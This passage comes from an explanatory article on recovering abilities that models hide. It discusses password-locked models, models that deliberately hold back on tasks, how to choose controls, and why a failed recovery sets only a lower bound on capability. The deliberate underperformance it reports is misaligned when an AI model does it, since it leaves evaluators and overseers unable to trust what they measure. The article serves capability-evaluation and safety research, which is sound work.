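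A low EDL or a small number of parameters doesn't prove recovery, though, because a simple habit, such as always capturing on e5, also takes little information to teach.

The control is the hardest part to get right. It should understand the problems as well as the model under test and lack only the ability in question. For a language model, that could mean repeating the pretraining without any text that teaches the ability, but pretraining is expensive and removing all such text is difficult. This is much more practical for chess networks, because researchers can select training games by rating.

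### When recovery fails

Failing to recover an ability doesn't show that the model lacks it. Reinforcement learning recovered little of some locked models' math ability, although the models showed that ability when given the password. Taylor and colleagues found that training a model on tasks where it wasn't holding back didn't restore its performance on tasks where it was. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, note that people have sometimes found abilities in models long after the models were released. A test result is therefore best read as a minimum for what the model can do. Testers can make a negative result more convincing by showing that the same method recovers a known hidden ability in a similar model.

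All the training methods also need correct answers or a way to recognize them. These are easy to get for programs and chess moves, but much harder for a long-term plan or a scientific theory. If people can't produce good demonstrations, they may have to use mediocre ones, and training on those left the locked models well short of their full ability. Karan and Du's method needs neither demonstrations nor a checker, but it depends on the model's most likely answers being good.

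When nobody can check the answers, these methods can bring out what a model learned from its best sources and help it combine what it learned from several, but they can't reliably go further. Being able to check the answers removes that limit. Leela, for example, could surpass human players because the rules of chess determine who won each game.
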